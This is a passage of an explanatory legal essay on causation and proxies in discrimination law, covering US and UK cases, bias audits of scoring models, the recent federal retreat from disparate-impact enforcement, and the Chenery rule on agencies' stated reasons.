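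British law is more favourable to Beth. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that race discrimination is established if race had a "significant influence" on the outcome, and the Court of Appeal later explained that "significant" means more than trivial. The claimant does not have to prove that race was decisive. She does not have to prove hostility either, because intention is irrelevant to direct discrimination in the UK (Sargeant and Magnusson, *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, 2025). When the tribunal calculates compensation, however, it reduces the award for lost earnings to reflect the chance that the employer would have made the same decision lawfully, though it can still compensate the claimant for injury to her feelings.

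### Who wins, and what they get

The table assumes that the deduction is for whatever each law forbids, and that everybody accepts the marks.

| Law | Ana (63 reduced to 58) | Beth (50 reduced to 45) |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution (*Mt. Healthy*, *Lesage*) | Wins: job, lost pay, damages | No job or damages; can seek an order against a continuing practice |
| Title VII under *Price Waterhouse*, 1989–91 | Wins: job, back pay | Loses |
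| Title VII discrimination since 1991 | Wins: job, back pay, damages | Wins: declaration, order to stop, legal costs |
| Title VII retaliation (*Nassar*) | Wins: job, back pay, damages | Loses |
| Age discrimination, private employer (*Gross*) | Wins: job, back pay | Loses |
| Race discrimination in contracts (*Comcast*) | Wins: damages | Loses, unless the deduction itself counts as an injury |
| Age discrimination, federal employer (*Babb*) | Wins: job, back pay | Wins: forward-looking relief only |
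| UK Equality Act 2010 | Wins: compensation for lost pay and injury to feelings | Wins: compensation for injury to feelings, little or nothing for lost pay |

Ana wins under every test, which makes the tests look more alike than they are. Suppose a flood destroys the score sheets. Everyone agrees that the employer deducted points, but nobody can show how many, or what either woman had earned. Under Title VII's discrimination rule, the employer cannot prove its defence, so both women get full relief. Under *Gross*, *Nassar* and *Comcast*, neither woman can prove but-for causation, so both lose. The evidence is often this poor in real disputes, and the burden of proof can matter more than the definition of causation.

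### Reasons found later

The *Price Waterhouse* plurality also said that an employer cannot rely on a lawful reason that did not motivate it when it made the decision, because proving that a decision would have been justified does not prove that the employer would have made it. If credit cases followed this rule, the loan officer who never opened the woman's file could not rely on any debts it showed.

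*After-acquired evidence* is evidence of a reason that the employer discovers only after its decision, like the copied documents in *McKennon*. It can affect only the remedy. Suppose Ana's employer finds out a year later that she forged a certificate, and proves that it would have refused her for that alone. It has still discriminated against her. She will probably not get the job, but following *McKennon*, a court would normally start by calculating back pay up to the date of the discovery.

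Oddly, this can leave Ana, who committed forgery, better off than Beth. Under Title VII, Ana may get a year's back pay, while Beth gets none because the employer already knew about her low mark when it made its decision. Ana can recover because, without the forbidden factor, she would have held the job until the employer discovered the forgery.

### Is the defence fair?

The argument from *Mt. Healthy* is persuasive about remedies. An unbiased employer would have given Beth 50 points and not hired her. Ordering this employer to hire her would leave her better off than she would have been without the discrimination, and perhaps put her ahead of candidates who earned 58 or 59.

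This argument is weaker as a reason for denying liability, because a declaration that the employer broke the law gives Beth no advantage over anybody. The Court also worried that an employee could use protected conduct to shield himself from a bad performance review. That concern applies to conduct an employee can choose, such as a teacher's call to a radio station, but not to a characteristic like sex. And if Beth loses outright, the employer has no reason to stop deducting points from weak candidates.

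The more serious difficulty is that a court deciding what would have happened has to rely on files the employer wrote and witnesses it employs. Breyer, dissenting in *Gross*, observed that but-for causation works well for physical events but badly for motives, because it requires deciding what somebody would have done if his thoughts had been different. He concluded that the employer should bear the burden of proof, since it knows more about its own thinking. That is sensible, though the same knowledge makes it easier for the employer to produce a convincing story.

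The justices in *Price Waterhouse* disagreed about how much to trust an employer's claim that it would have made the same decision anyway. The plurality expected objective evidence in most cases. Justice White thought the employer's credible testimony could be enough. The plurality called that suggestion "baffling" where a court had already disbelieved the employer about its motives. Even honest partners would have struggled to say what they would have done about Hopkins, because the firm had no fixed pass mark for partnership. A psychologist also testified that stereotypes had probably influenced some of the neutral-sounding criticism, and deleting the remark about charm school would not have removed that influence.

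### When the decider is a model

Nobody can repeat the partners' discussion of Hopkins with her sex changed, but if a computer model does the marking, the employer can run Ana's application again with the forbidden factor altered. Her mark rises from 58 to 63, so the factor influenced the model and changed the result. Beth's mark rises from 45 to 50, so the factor influenced the model, but she would have been rejected anyway. An auditor can repeat the test for every rejected candidate without relying on anybody's memory or honesty.

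The test works only if the employer has kept the application, the pass mark and the exact version of the model it used. If a manager made the final decision after seeing the applicant's mark, a rerun shows what mark the model would have given but not what the manager would have decided.

Some models also give different answers to the same input. Suppose a model rejects an applicant in 60 of 100 runs with the forbidden factor and in 45 of 100 without it. Assuming the factor never helps her, it accounts for 15 of the 60 rejections, or one in four. The factor clearly influences the model, but these figures alone would not show that it more likely than not caused her own rejection. She would have a good case under a motivating-factor test but a poor one under *Gross*.

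The problem is harder when other parts of the application carry the same information. Suppose Clara earns 64 points, but the model takes off 5 because the form records that she is a woman and another 5 because she attended a women's college, leaving her with 54. If the auditor changes only her sex or only the college, her score rises to 59 and she still fails. Testing one input at a time, he would conclude that neither affected the result, yet with both changed she scores 64 and gets the job.

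The *Price Waterhouse* plurality used a similar example against strict but-for causation. If two forces push an object and either would have moved it alone, the test implies that neither caused the movement, which the plurality thought absurd. An auditor testing a model can at least change both inputs together, if he knows which ones to change.

Deleting the sex field before training the model might not help Clara either, because a model trained without it could take 10 points off for the college instead. "What would have happened without the forbidden factor?" can therefore mean running the same model on a changed application or training a new model without the factor, and the two can give different answers.

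The auditor also cannot change everything connected with sex. Clara's career breaks, working hours and previous salary might all have been different if she were a man, but an application with all of them changed describes a different person, and the employer may be entitled to consider some of them. Zatz (2017), in *Disparate Impact and the Unity of Equality Law*, gives an example from disability law. An applicant loses a job because her disability prevents her from using a tool that the employer requires everyone to use. The employer may never have considered her disability, but she would have been hired without it. If a model made that decision, and an auditor changed the entry for "disabled" but not the entry for "cannot use the tool", the model would still reject her.

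## Neutral factors that stand in for forbidden ones

Most of the neutral factors that employers and lenders use, like the tool requirement in Zatz's example, affect some groups more than others. Discrimination law has to distinguish factors that provide information about the applicant herself from those that mainly indicate which group she belongs to.

A *proxy* is a neutral factor that predicts an outcome partly or wholly because it reveals a protected characteristic. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) gives a definition that a computer can check: a component of a model is a proxy if it correlates closely with the protected characteristic and causally influences the model's output. An applicant's first name reliably reveals her sex, but it is not a proxy in a model that gives names no weight.

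Passing this test does not show why a component predicts the outcome. Income may correlate with race and strongly influence a credit model, but people with less money also find it harder to repay, whatever their race. Often the same factor both stands in for a forbidden one and predicts the outcome in its own right, and separating the two effects takes some calculation.

### Redlining and accidental proxies

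For much of the twentieth century, American mortgage lenders marked off Black neighbourhoods on maps and refused to lend there, a practice known as redlining. Their rules mentioned only addresses, but a lender who selects addresses in order to avoid Black borrowers still commits disparate treatment. As with the pension tables, proof that borrowers in those neighbourhoods defaulted more often would not help him.

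A model can produce a similar result without anybody intending it. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce prediction errors, so if the lender deletes race from the data, the weight can move to other factors, such as Clara's college. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, expect this problem to grow as AI systems improve and data sets get larger. The lender here did not choose the factor because of its effect, so under US law a claim against him would normally have to rest on disparate impact.

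### How deleting a factor creates a proxy

Suppose that an applicant's true risk of default is

risk = 0.10 + 0.10x + 0.10g

where x is 1 for people with a thin credit file (a record of very few past loans) and 0 for everybody else, and g is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for non-members. A non-member with an ordinary file has a 10 per cent risk. A thin file adds ten points, and so does group membership. Members make up 60 per cent of the people with thin files but only 20 per cent of the rest.

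The lender deletes g and trains the model again, so the model can distinguish only thin files from ordinary ones and predicts the average risk for each:

- thin files: 0.10 + 0.10 + (0.10 × 0.60) = 0.26
- ordinary files: 0.10 + (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.12

The difference is 0.14, so the weight on a thin file has risen from 0.10 to 0.14. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. In general, the new weight is the factor's own weight plus the deleted characteristic's weight times the difference in how common that characteristic is among people with and without the factor: 0.10 + 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.14.

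Ten of the fourteen points are there because people with thin files default more often than others in the same group. The other four are the effect of group membership, for which a thin file acts as a proxy. Nobody added those four deliberately, and a lawyer would see nothing wrong with the list of inputs.

Even if thin files had no link of their own with default, the formula would give them a weight of 0.04 entirely because of their correlation with g, which would make them a pure proxy. The extra four points would disappear if thin files were equally common in both groups.

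The ten points that belong to the thin file itself may not be causal either. People who have borrowed little may be worse at managing debt, or they may just be younger. Group membership presumably does not cause default, and may predict it only because members have smaller savings. If so, g might no longer predict default once a lender recorded savings, and the extra four points that thin files gained as a proxy for g when it was deleted would disappear too.

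### Pope and Sydnor's remedy

Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) proposes a different solution. The lender estimates the model with g included, so that every factor gets its own weight. When it scores applicants, it gives everyone the average value of g instead of their own.

Suppose half of all applicants have thin files. Members are then 40 per cent of applicants, and the weight on thin files is back to 0.10. Each applicant's score is 0.10 + 0.10x + (0.10 × 0.40), or 24 per cent for a thin file and 14 per cent for an ordinary one.

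| | Share of applicants | True risk | Model without g | Pope and Sydnor's method | Model without g or x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin file, member | 30% | 30% | 26% | 24% | 19% |
| Thin file, non-member | 20% | 20% | 26% | 24% | 19% |
| Ordinary file, member | 10% | 20% | 12% | 14% | 19% |
| Ordinary file, non-member | 40% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 19% |
| Average error (points) | | 0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
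| Gap between the groups' average scores (points) | | 14.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 0 |

Pope and Sydnor say that their method eliminates proxy effects and preserves more accuracy than banning a contentious factor outright. The table supports this, since the average error is 4.8 points under their method and 7.2 if the lender also stops using thin files. But their method is less accurate than deleting g, because the four extra points improved the model's predictions. It also leaves a gap of 4.2 points between the groups, because members more often have thin files and thin files do predict default in this example.

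Small differences in scores can change who gets a loan. If the lender refuses everyone with a score above 25 per cent, it will reject everybody with a thin file when it uses the model without g, including the non-members whose true risk is only 20 per cent. If it uses Pope and Sydnor's method, it will accept everybody with a thin file, including the members whose true risk is 30 per cent.

The legal objection is that the method uses g. The lender has to know each past borrower's group, and it lowers the weight on thin files because of what that information shows. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the US government, treats even a race-neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A defender could answer that an applicant's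 own group doesn't affect her score. Two people with thin files both get 24 per cent, whichever group they belong to. The method also aims to remove the influence of group membership, not to reach a particular balance, which is why a gap remains.

That is a good answer, but a lender could not safely rely on it. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss a similar case in which teachers' recommendation letters are biased against one race. Only an algorithm with access to race can detect that students of that race get better college grades than their letters suggest, and correct for it. Kleinberg and colleagues say the law on this is not entirely clear. In the lending example, a court that looked only at inputs would, oddly, approve the model in which group membership supplies four of the fourteen points and object to the one in which it supplies none.

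### Gillis's case against policing inputs

Regulators have traditionally checked for discrimination in lending by examining the inputs to the decision. Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that this no longer works, because modern data sets contain so many correlations, and machine learning is so flexible, that excluding race from a model's inputs cannot rule out its use.

Her evidence, set out in *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (2023), is a simulation. She took mortgage data collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, simulated default rates, fitted a model to 2,000 "old" customers and examined its predictions for 2,000 "new" ones. Because the defaults are simulated, the exercise can show what a pricing model can do but not how often real lenders' models do it.

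Simple probability also supports her. Imagine two groups of equal size and ten yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether he has a particular make of phone or applied at a particular hour. Each fact is true of 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, and within each group the facts are independent. If you know only that one fact is true of someone, there is a 60 per cent chance that he belongs to the first group. If you know only that five are true, the chance is 88 per cent, and if all ten are true it is 98 per cent. A regulator who examined each fact separately might approve all ten.

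A regulator could instead restrict lenders to a short list of approved inputs. Gillis objects that this would greatly reduce accuracy and entrench existing disadvantage. An approved list would probably start with conventional credit history, which favours people who have already had credit.

Gillis would have regulators measure disparities in a model's outputs, even when investigating disparate treatment. This would catch a proxy made up of many harmless-looking inputs. But an outcome measure cannot distinguish a proxy effect from a real difference in risk without further analysis. In the lending example, a regulator would see a gap of 5.8 points, of which 4.2 would remain if the proxy effect were removed. Regulators would also need to know each applicant's race, which lenders often do not record. Agencies have instead estimated race from surnames and addresses. Critics quoted in the FTC's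 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* say this method has high error rates for racial minorities.

Other scholars still want to test inputs, but with statistics. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a test, based on Title VII, that an algorithm's designers and reviewers would apply to its inputs. Such a test could expose the four borrowed points in the thin-file example. It would be less effective on the ten small facts, since each contributes so little.

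### *Griggs* and the three steps

American disparate impact law began with a case about an employer's proxy for race, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required job applicants and employees seeking better positions to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. The Supreme Court found that neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. Zatz recounts that 12 per cent of Black people in the state had high school diplomas, compared with 34 per cent of white people.

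The lower courts had found that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court ruled against it anyway, holding that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and a claim now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice and proves that it causes a disparate impact.
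2. The employer proves that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that it refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact. Lawyers call this a *less discriminatory alternative*.

In 1989 the Supreme Court held that, at the second step, the employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, leaving the plaintiff to disprove it. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991 and put the burden of proof on the employer.

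These steps give employers less trouble than critics suggest, at least in court. In *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?*, Selmi (2006) surveyed the cases and found that plaintiffs rarely won except when they challenged written tests, because judges accepted most of the justifications employers offered. Many of the successful plaintiffs also won on a claim of intentional discrimination. According to the FTC's statement, however, the business necessity defence often gives little protection in practice. Both could be right, because an employer that would probably win at trial may still drop a useful test to avoid the lawsuit, and Selmi's survey of court decisions would not include that decision.

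### Hidden intent or harmful effects?

In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact exists only to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase it takes from Justice Scalia. This is the hidden-motive account that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. The office adds that an employer's refusal to adopt an equally good alternative is also a sign of such a motive.

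The facts of *Griggs* fit this theory quite well. The Court noted that Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. This history makes the finding that it had no discriminatory intent hard to believe.

But the Supreme Court accepted that finding and still held the company liable. It gave consequences as its reason, and the decision is hard to read as a disguised ruling about motive. Scholars have offered several explanations of why consequences should matter on their own. *The Accumulation of Disadvantages* interprets *Griggs* as making employers share responsibility for an earlier wrong, the inferior education that Black applicants had received. Selmi traces the doctrine to the narrower aim of dealing with seniority systems and written tests that prolonged the effects of past intentional discrimination.

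Zatz's explanation is closer to ordinary causation. He compares disparate impact to evidence that a toxin causes cancer. Such evidence shows that exposure made some people ill, but not which people. The same reasoning applies to the diploma figures. If Black residents had held diplomas at the white rate, another 22 in every 100 would have met the requirement. Since 88 in every 100 did not meet it, about a quarter of those excluded were excluded because of their race, even if nobody at the company thought about race. The other three-quarters resemble Beth, who would have lost the job anyway. The calculation assumes that race alone explains the difference in diploma rates, which is reasonable for a state that had segregated its schools.

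The choice between these theories matters a great deal for automated decisions. A lender who deletes g in good faith, not knowing that the weight on thin files has risen, has no hidden motive. If disparate impact law is only a way to detect intent, it hardly applies to him, but if it concerns effects, he has to justify the fourteen points despite his good faith.

The best argument for the intent theory is constitutional. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. Scalia warned that the law was pushing employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability. That pressure is real,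 and it grows as business necessity becomes harder to prove.

### When accuracy is a justification

An employer's main defence of a neutral test is evidence that it predicts good work. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted guidelines that describe three ways to provide this evidence. An employer can show that scores correlate with performance, that the test resembles the work, or that it measures a trait the work requires.

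However, the evidence has to concern the right outcome. A model may accurately predict which employees their managers will promote, but that accuracy is no defence if the managers are biased. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of using arrest records to predict future crime, where past discrimination may have affected who was arrested. They see an advantage in algorithms here, because there is a record of the outcome the designers chose to predict.

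Accurately predicting the right outcome may not be a sufficient defense if a less discriminatory alternative exists. The thin-file lender could easily prove that thin files predict default. A plaintiff could then propose Pope and Sydnor's method, which narrows the gap between the groups from 5.8 points to 4.2 but raises the average error from 4.0 to 4.8. Whether she wins depends on how well an alternative has to perform.

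The Office of Legal Counsel says that a plaintiff's proposed alternative must be as effective as the employer's method, taking costs into account, and that the employer should win if this is reasonably debatable. The plaintiff would then lose because her alternative has 0.8 points more error. *The Accumulation of Disadvantages* reads *Griggs* as requiring the valid test that does least harm to Black applicants, even at some extra cost, provided the cost is not prohibitive. Under that reading, the plaintiff would have a good chance of winning.

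This shows a weakness in accuracy as a defence. The model without g is more accurate than Pope and Sydnor's because it uses thin files as a proxy for group membership. If even a slight loss of accuracy rules out an alternative, a lender can defend a proxy because it improves accuracy, even when the improvement comes from what the proxy reveals about group membership.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* recognises that it is difficult to compare two algorithms whose results are close but not identical. It suggests that lawmakers gradually develop caps on a variable's proxy power. It would leave plaintiffs to find the alternatives, as long as they can get the data to test them. That access is essential, because a rejected applicant cannot design a better model for a lender without seeing its data.

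### Britain and the European Union

UK law treats the use of some proxies as direct discrimination, which a decision-maker generally cannot justify. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, UK law does this when a neutral criterion corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic, and EU law does the same. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay when his wife did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly on grounds of sex.

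Pregnancy also counts as an exact proxy for sex, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. It seems to be enough that only women can be affected. Clara, who lost five points for attending a women's college, could therefore argue that the employer had discriminated against her directly, even if it had deleted the sex field and never thought about the matter.

A thin credit file is not an exact proxy, since 40 per cent of the people who have one are outside the protected group, so a claim about it would have to be for indirect discrimination. The claimant must show that the lender's criterion puts her group at a particular disadvantage, but need not show that it disadvantages every member or explain why it has that effect. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants were less likely to pass a test they needed for promotion, and nobody knew why.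 The UK Supreme Court let the claims go ahead, but added that an employer could still defeat the claim of someone who had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or not turning up.

The UK court has said that the law aims for equality of results unless a disparity is justified, so British law is clearly concerned with effects. Since 2024 the Equality Act has also protected people outside the disadvantaged group who suffer the same disadvantage. Someone outside the group who has a thin credit file, and whom the lender scores at 26 per cent when his true risk is 20 per cent, could perhaps bring his own claim.

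Accuracy helps the lender when it has to justify the criterion. The criterion must be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, while the EU directives require means that are "appropriate and necessary". Avoiding bad loans is clearly a legitimate aim, but proportionality also requires a court to weigh the criterion's benefit against the harm it does, which the three American steps do not directly require. A lender could struggle to justify four extra points on every thin file for a gain of 0.8 points in average accuracy, especially since the burden of proof is on the lender.

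### The federal withdrawal

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That August the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, removed disparate impact from its examination manual and said it would look only for disparate treatment, according to the OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).

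The EEOC stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that could contain inherent biases. The CFPB's April 2026 rule likewise ended disparate-impact enforcement for credit. The Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on Title VII on June 9 and, three days later, a second opinion concluding that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination.

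The June 9 opinion would make employers' defences much easier. It treats aptitude tests, background checks and educational requirements as presumptively job-related, and an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful. This is difficult to reconcile with the word "necessity" in the statute. The Office replies that courts have sometimes read "necessary" to mean useful, and that a stricter standard would force employers to adopt racial quotas. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court may be willing to treat Title VII the same way, but it has not done so. Civil rights groups reject the opinion. Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC argues in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality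 of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) that employers must still deal with practices that cause unjustified disparities. In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines on testing, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave up disparate-impact claims "in any context" on August 7, 2026. It had brought such claims against car dealers under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and under its general power to stop "unfair" business practices, but it concluded in its policy statement that neither law authorises them. Its argument about unfairness is strong, because that law does not mention discrimination, list any protected groups or define when a disparity is justified. The FTC also agreed to relax obligations that it had imposed on two dealer groups and an individual in earlier settlements.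 It will continue to bring disparate-treatment claims in credit cases.

None of this repeals a statute. An employee can still sue under Title VII, and the June opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, likewise says that agencies and the president cannot undo what Congress has enacted. But private plaintiffs rarely have an agency's power to demand records, and without those records, proxies inside a model are hard to find.

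### New Jersey's rule

Some states have done the opposite. On December 15, 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule under state law, covering employment, housing, home lending and other areas. On September 3, 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down the rule.

In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports that, according to the association, the rule covers credit history and minimum income requirements and lets a challenger rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants. In housing and home lending, the business must also prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, a point on which the plaintiff bears the burden at the third step of a Title VII claim. The association argues that the safest way to comply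 is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. It claims that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides it. No judge had ruled when Romero reported the case, the day after the association sued.

The argument about the burden of proof has some force. A lender can build thousands of slightly different models from the same data, and proving that none of them would have done less harm is nearly impossible. An anxious lender might just adjust its model until the racial disparities disappeared.

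It is less clear that every attempt to comply would be race-conscious in a way the law forbids. A lender that reduces the weight on thin files from 0.14 to 0.10 has used information about race to remove a penalty that came from race. A second lender that reduces the weight to zero closes the gap completely, but only by ignoring good evidence that thin files predict default. The second lender is doing the racial balancing that the association describes, while the first has a much better claim to be treating applicants alike.

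## Why agencies are judged only on the reasons they gave

In discrimination cases, courts mostly check whether a forbidden factor was among the decision-maker's reasons. American administrative law requires more of government agencies, which must have adequate reasons and state them when they act. Under the *Chenery rule*, a court may uphold an agency's discretionary decision only on those stated reasons. The rule comes from a dispute over shares in a utility company, which the Supreme Court heard twice.

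### The managers' shares

Christopher Chenery and his colleagues controlled the Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned water, gas and electric companies in thirteen states. In 1935 Congress ordered such holding companies to simplify their structures, under plans that the Securities and Exchange Commission found "fair and equitable". The company filed its first plan in 1937. The Commission objected to the early versions because they gave part of the new company to the class of stock that gave the managers control. A fourth plan, in 1940, offered nearly everything to preferred stockholders.

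By then the managers had bought 12,407 preferred shares, almost 8 per cent of the total, for about $328,000. Under the plan, those shares would have a book value of about $1.16 million. Lawson and Postell's *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"* (2023) recounts that Chenery reported every purchase to the Commission and explained that he was protecting his control of the company against another buyer.

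The Commission accepted that the managers had been honest, disclosed everything and paid a fair price. It still ordered them to surrender their shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, while other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company. It said it was only applying a rule courts had already established, that managers may not buy their company's shares while reorganising it.

No such rule existed. One of the precedents the Commission cited concerned a scheme to defraud creditors, and others concerned trustees looking after other people's property. The Commission's lawyers later made a better argument in the Supreme Court. They said that managers control the timing and terms of a reorganisation, and that the Commission's long experience of reorganisations justified a strict approach.

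In 1943 the Court voted four to three not to uphold the order on that basis. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, agreed that Congress had let the Commission set higher standards than the courts had. But the Commission had not done so, and the Court would judge it "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

### The same order with new reasons

The company then asked the Commission to treat the managers' shares like everybody else's. In 1945 the Commission refused again, this time relying on its own judgment. It pointed out that managers decide dividends and accounting policy, draft the reorganisation plan and can amend it whenever they like. Managers who are also buying shares will be tempted to use these powers to keep the price low. Since outsiders could hardly ever establish whether managers had done so, the Commission thought it should deny the profit even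 to those who had acted in good faith.

An appeals court reversed this decision too, holding that the Commission could forbid such purchases only through a general rule. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the Commission by five votes to two. It held that an agency may announce a new standard while deciding a particular case, and said the Court's own view of the result was irrelevant. Justice Jackson, who had voted against the Commission in 1943, mocked the majority for deferring to the Commission's experience of "a problem with which it had never before been confronted".

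The majority and the dissenters disagreed about whether the Commission could penalise purchases that no rule had prohibited at the time. Frankfurter (1943) had told the Chief Justice privately that a general rule would have created "a totally different situation". Neither side thought that the Court should have supplied the missing reasons itself. A cynic could still put the change in outcome down to new justices, because all three dissenters from 1943 voted with the majority in 1947 and the two members of the old majority still on the Court dissented. Jackson blamed a shift in the Court's attitude.

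The two decisions are consistent if the rule is about who decides. In 1941 the Commission thought the courts had already settled the matter, so it never used the judgment Congress had given it. If the Supreme Court had accepted the lawyers' argument in 1943, the managers would have lost their profit because of a policy that no authorised body had adopted. The Commission adopted such a policy in 1945. The rule guaranteed neither a better result for the managers nor a lasting policy. Chenery complained in a later appeal that the Commission had since rejected that policy and never applied it to anyone else.

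### What the rule requires

An agency must give its reasons when it acts, rather than after someone sues. The reasons must be clear enough to review, because the Court said in 1947 that judges should not have to guess at an agency's theory, but the Court had said in 1943 that they did not need "artistic refinement". They must also come from the body that Congress authorised to decide, so the agency's lawyers and the judges cannot supply their own.

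The 1943 case concerned a formal order against particular people, but courts now apply the rule to every kind of agency action, including general regulations. They apply it whether the agency made a legal mistake, explained too little or found too few facts.

The rule has a limit where the law leaves the agency no choice. As Murphy (2018) explains in *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating*, it covers decisions that involve judgment and discretion, not those that the law compels. Suppose a federal statute bars anyone under 21 from holding a certain licence, and an official refuses a 19-year-old because of a family feud. The official's reason is disgraceful, but a court that sent the case back would only get the same refusal, and it would not be taking over anybody's discretion by upholding it. Had the applicant been 30 and the statute left the choice to the official,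 the court could not have filled in a better reason, however obvious. (Courts also excuse some mistakes as *harmless error*, a doctrine that the Supreme Court kept within narrow bounds in *Calcutt v. FDIC* in 2023.)

### Seatbelts and relevant factors

The reason an agency gives must be sound as well as timely. The leading test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, then cancelled the requirement in 1981. They had learned that carmakers planned to fit mostly automatic belts that drivers could easily detach, and they doubted that these would save many lives.

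All nine justices found the same hole in this explanation. If detachable belts were useless, the regulators could have required airbags instead, and they had not said why they rejected that option. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. A decision is normally "arbitrary and capricious", and so unlawful, if the agency does any of the following:

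- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem
- explains itself in a way that contradicts the evidence
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Pierce (2026) calls this a demanding version of the duty. The first item is administrative law's general ban on improper grounds. Each statute determines which factors are relevant, so the ban has no fixed content, unlike discrimination law's lists of protected characteristics. For example, a safety regulator may usually consider cost, but not if Congress has told it to consider health alone.

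The justices disagreed about the role of politics in the decision. Justice Rehnquist, writing for four of them, suspected that the regulators had changed course because a new president had taken office, and he thought an election was a perfectly good reason to reconsider a policy. He also noted that the regulators could still cancel the whole requirement if they gave a rational explanation. Instead, according to the Justice Department, the Secretary of Transportation required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. Carmakers therefore faced the opposite policy after the remand, whereas the remand in Chenery had left the outcome unchanged.

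### Why agencies get less leniency than courts

An appeal court can uphold a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, and judges uphold Acts of Congress on grounds that Congress never mentioned. But they uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave. In *The constitutional foundations of Chenery*, Stack (2007) finds the usual explanations for this rule inadequate. Some courts have attributed it to the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies operate, but Congress passed that Act after the 1943 Chenery decision and did not mention the rule. Others have said that judges cannot review a decision without knowing the reasons for it, but judges review statutes and lower-court judgments without relying on the reasons given for them.

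Stack's own explanation is based on the fact that agencies exercise power delegated by Congress. When Congress delegated power to make binding decisions, the Supreme Court once required it to give the agency a standard to follow and to make the agency state its grounds for using the power. Modern cases on delegation mention only the standard. Stack argues that the *Chenery* rule preserves the second requirement, and so stops Congress from delegating power to bind people without making the agency justify how it uses that power.

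The rule also lets the public know whom to blame. Stack argues that it ensures accountable officials, and not only their lawyers, have accepted the grounds for a decision. In a debate reported in the Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (1999), Judge Laurence Silberman described a judge who thinks of a good argument and asks the agency's lawyer, in a friendly way, whether the agency means to make it. The lawyer wants to win and says yes, and without the rule the judge's argument would become government policy.

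A third justification is that the rule makes agencies think harder. At the same debate, the law professor Ronald Levin said that once a policy is in place, an agency becomes attached to it and will make any argument that might save it. Reasons produced at that stage may not reflect a balanced judgment. Silberman added that an agency will examine a policy more carefully at the start if it knows it cannot improve its reasons later.

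### The critics

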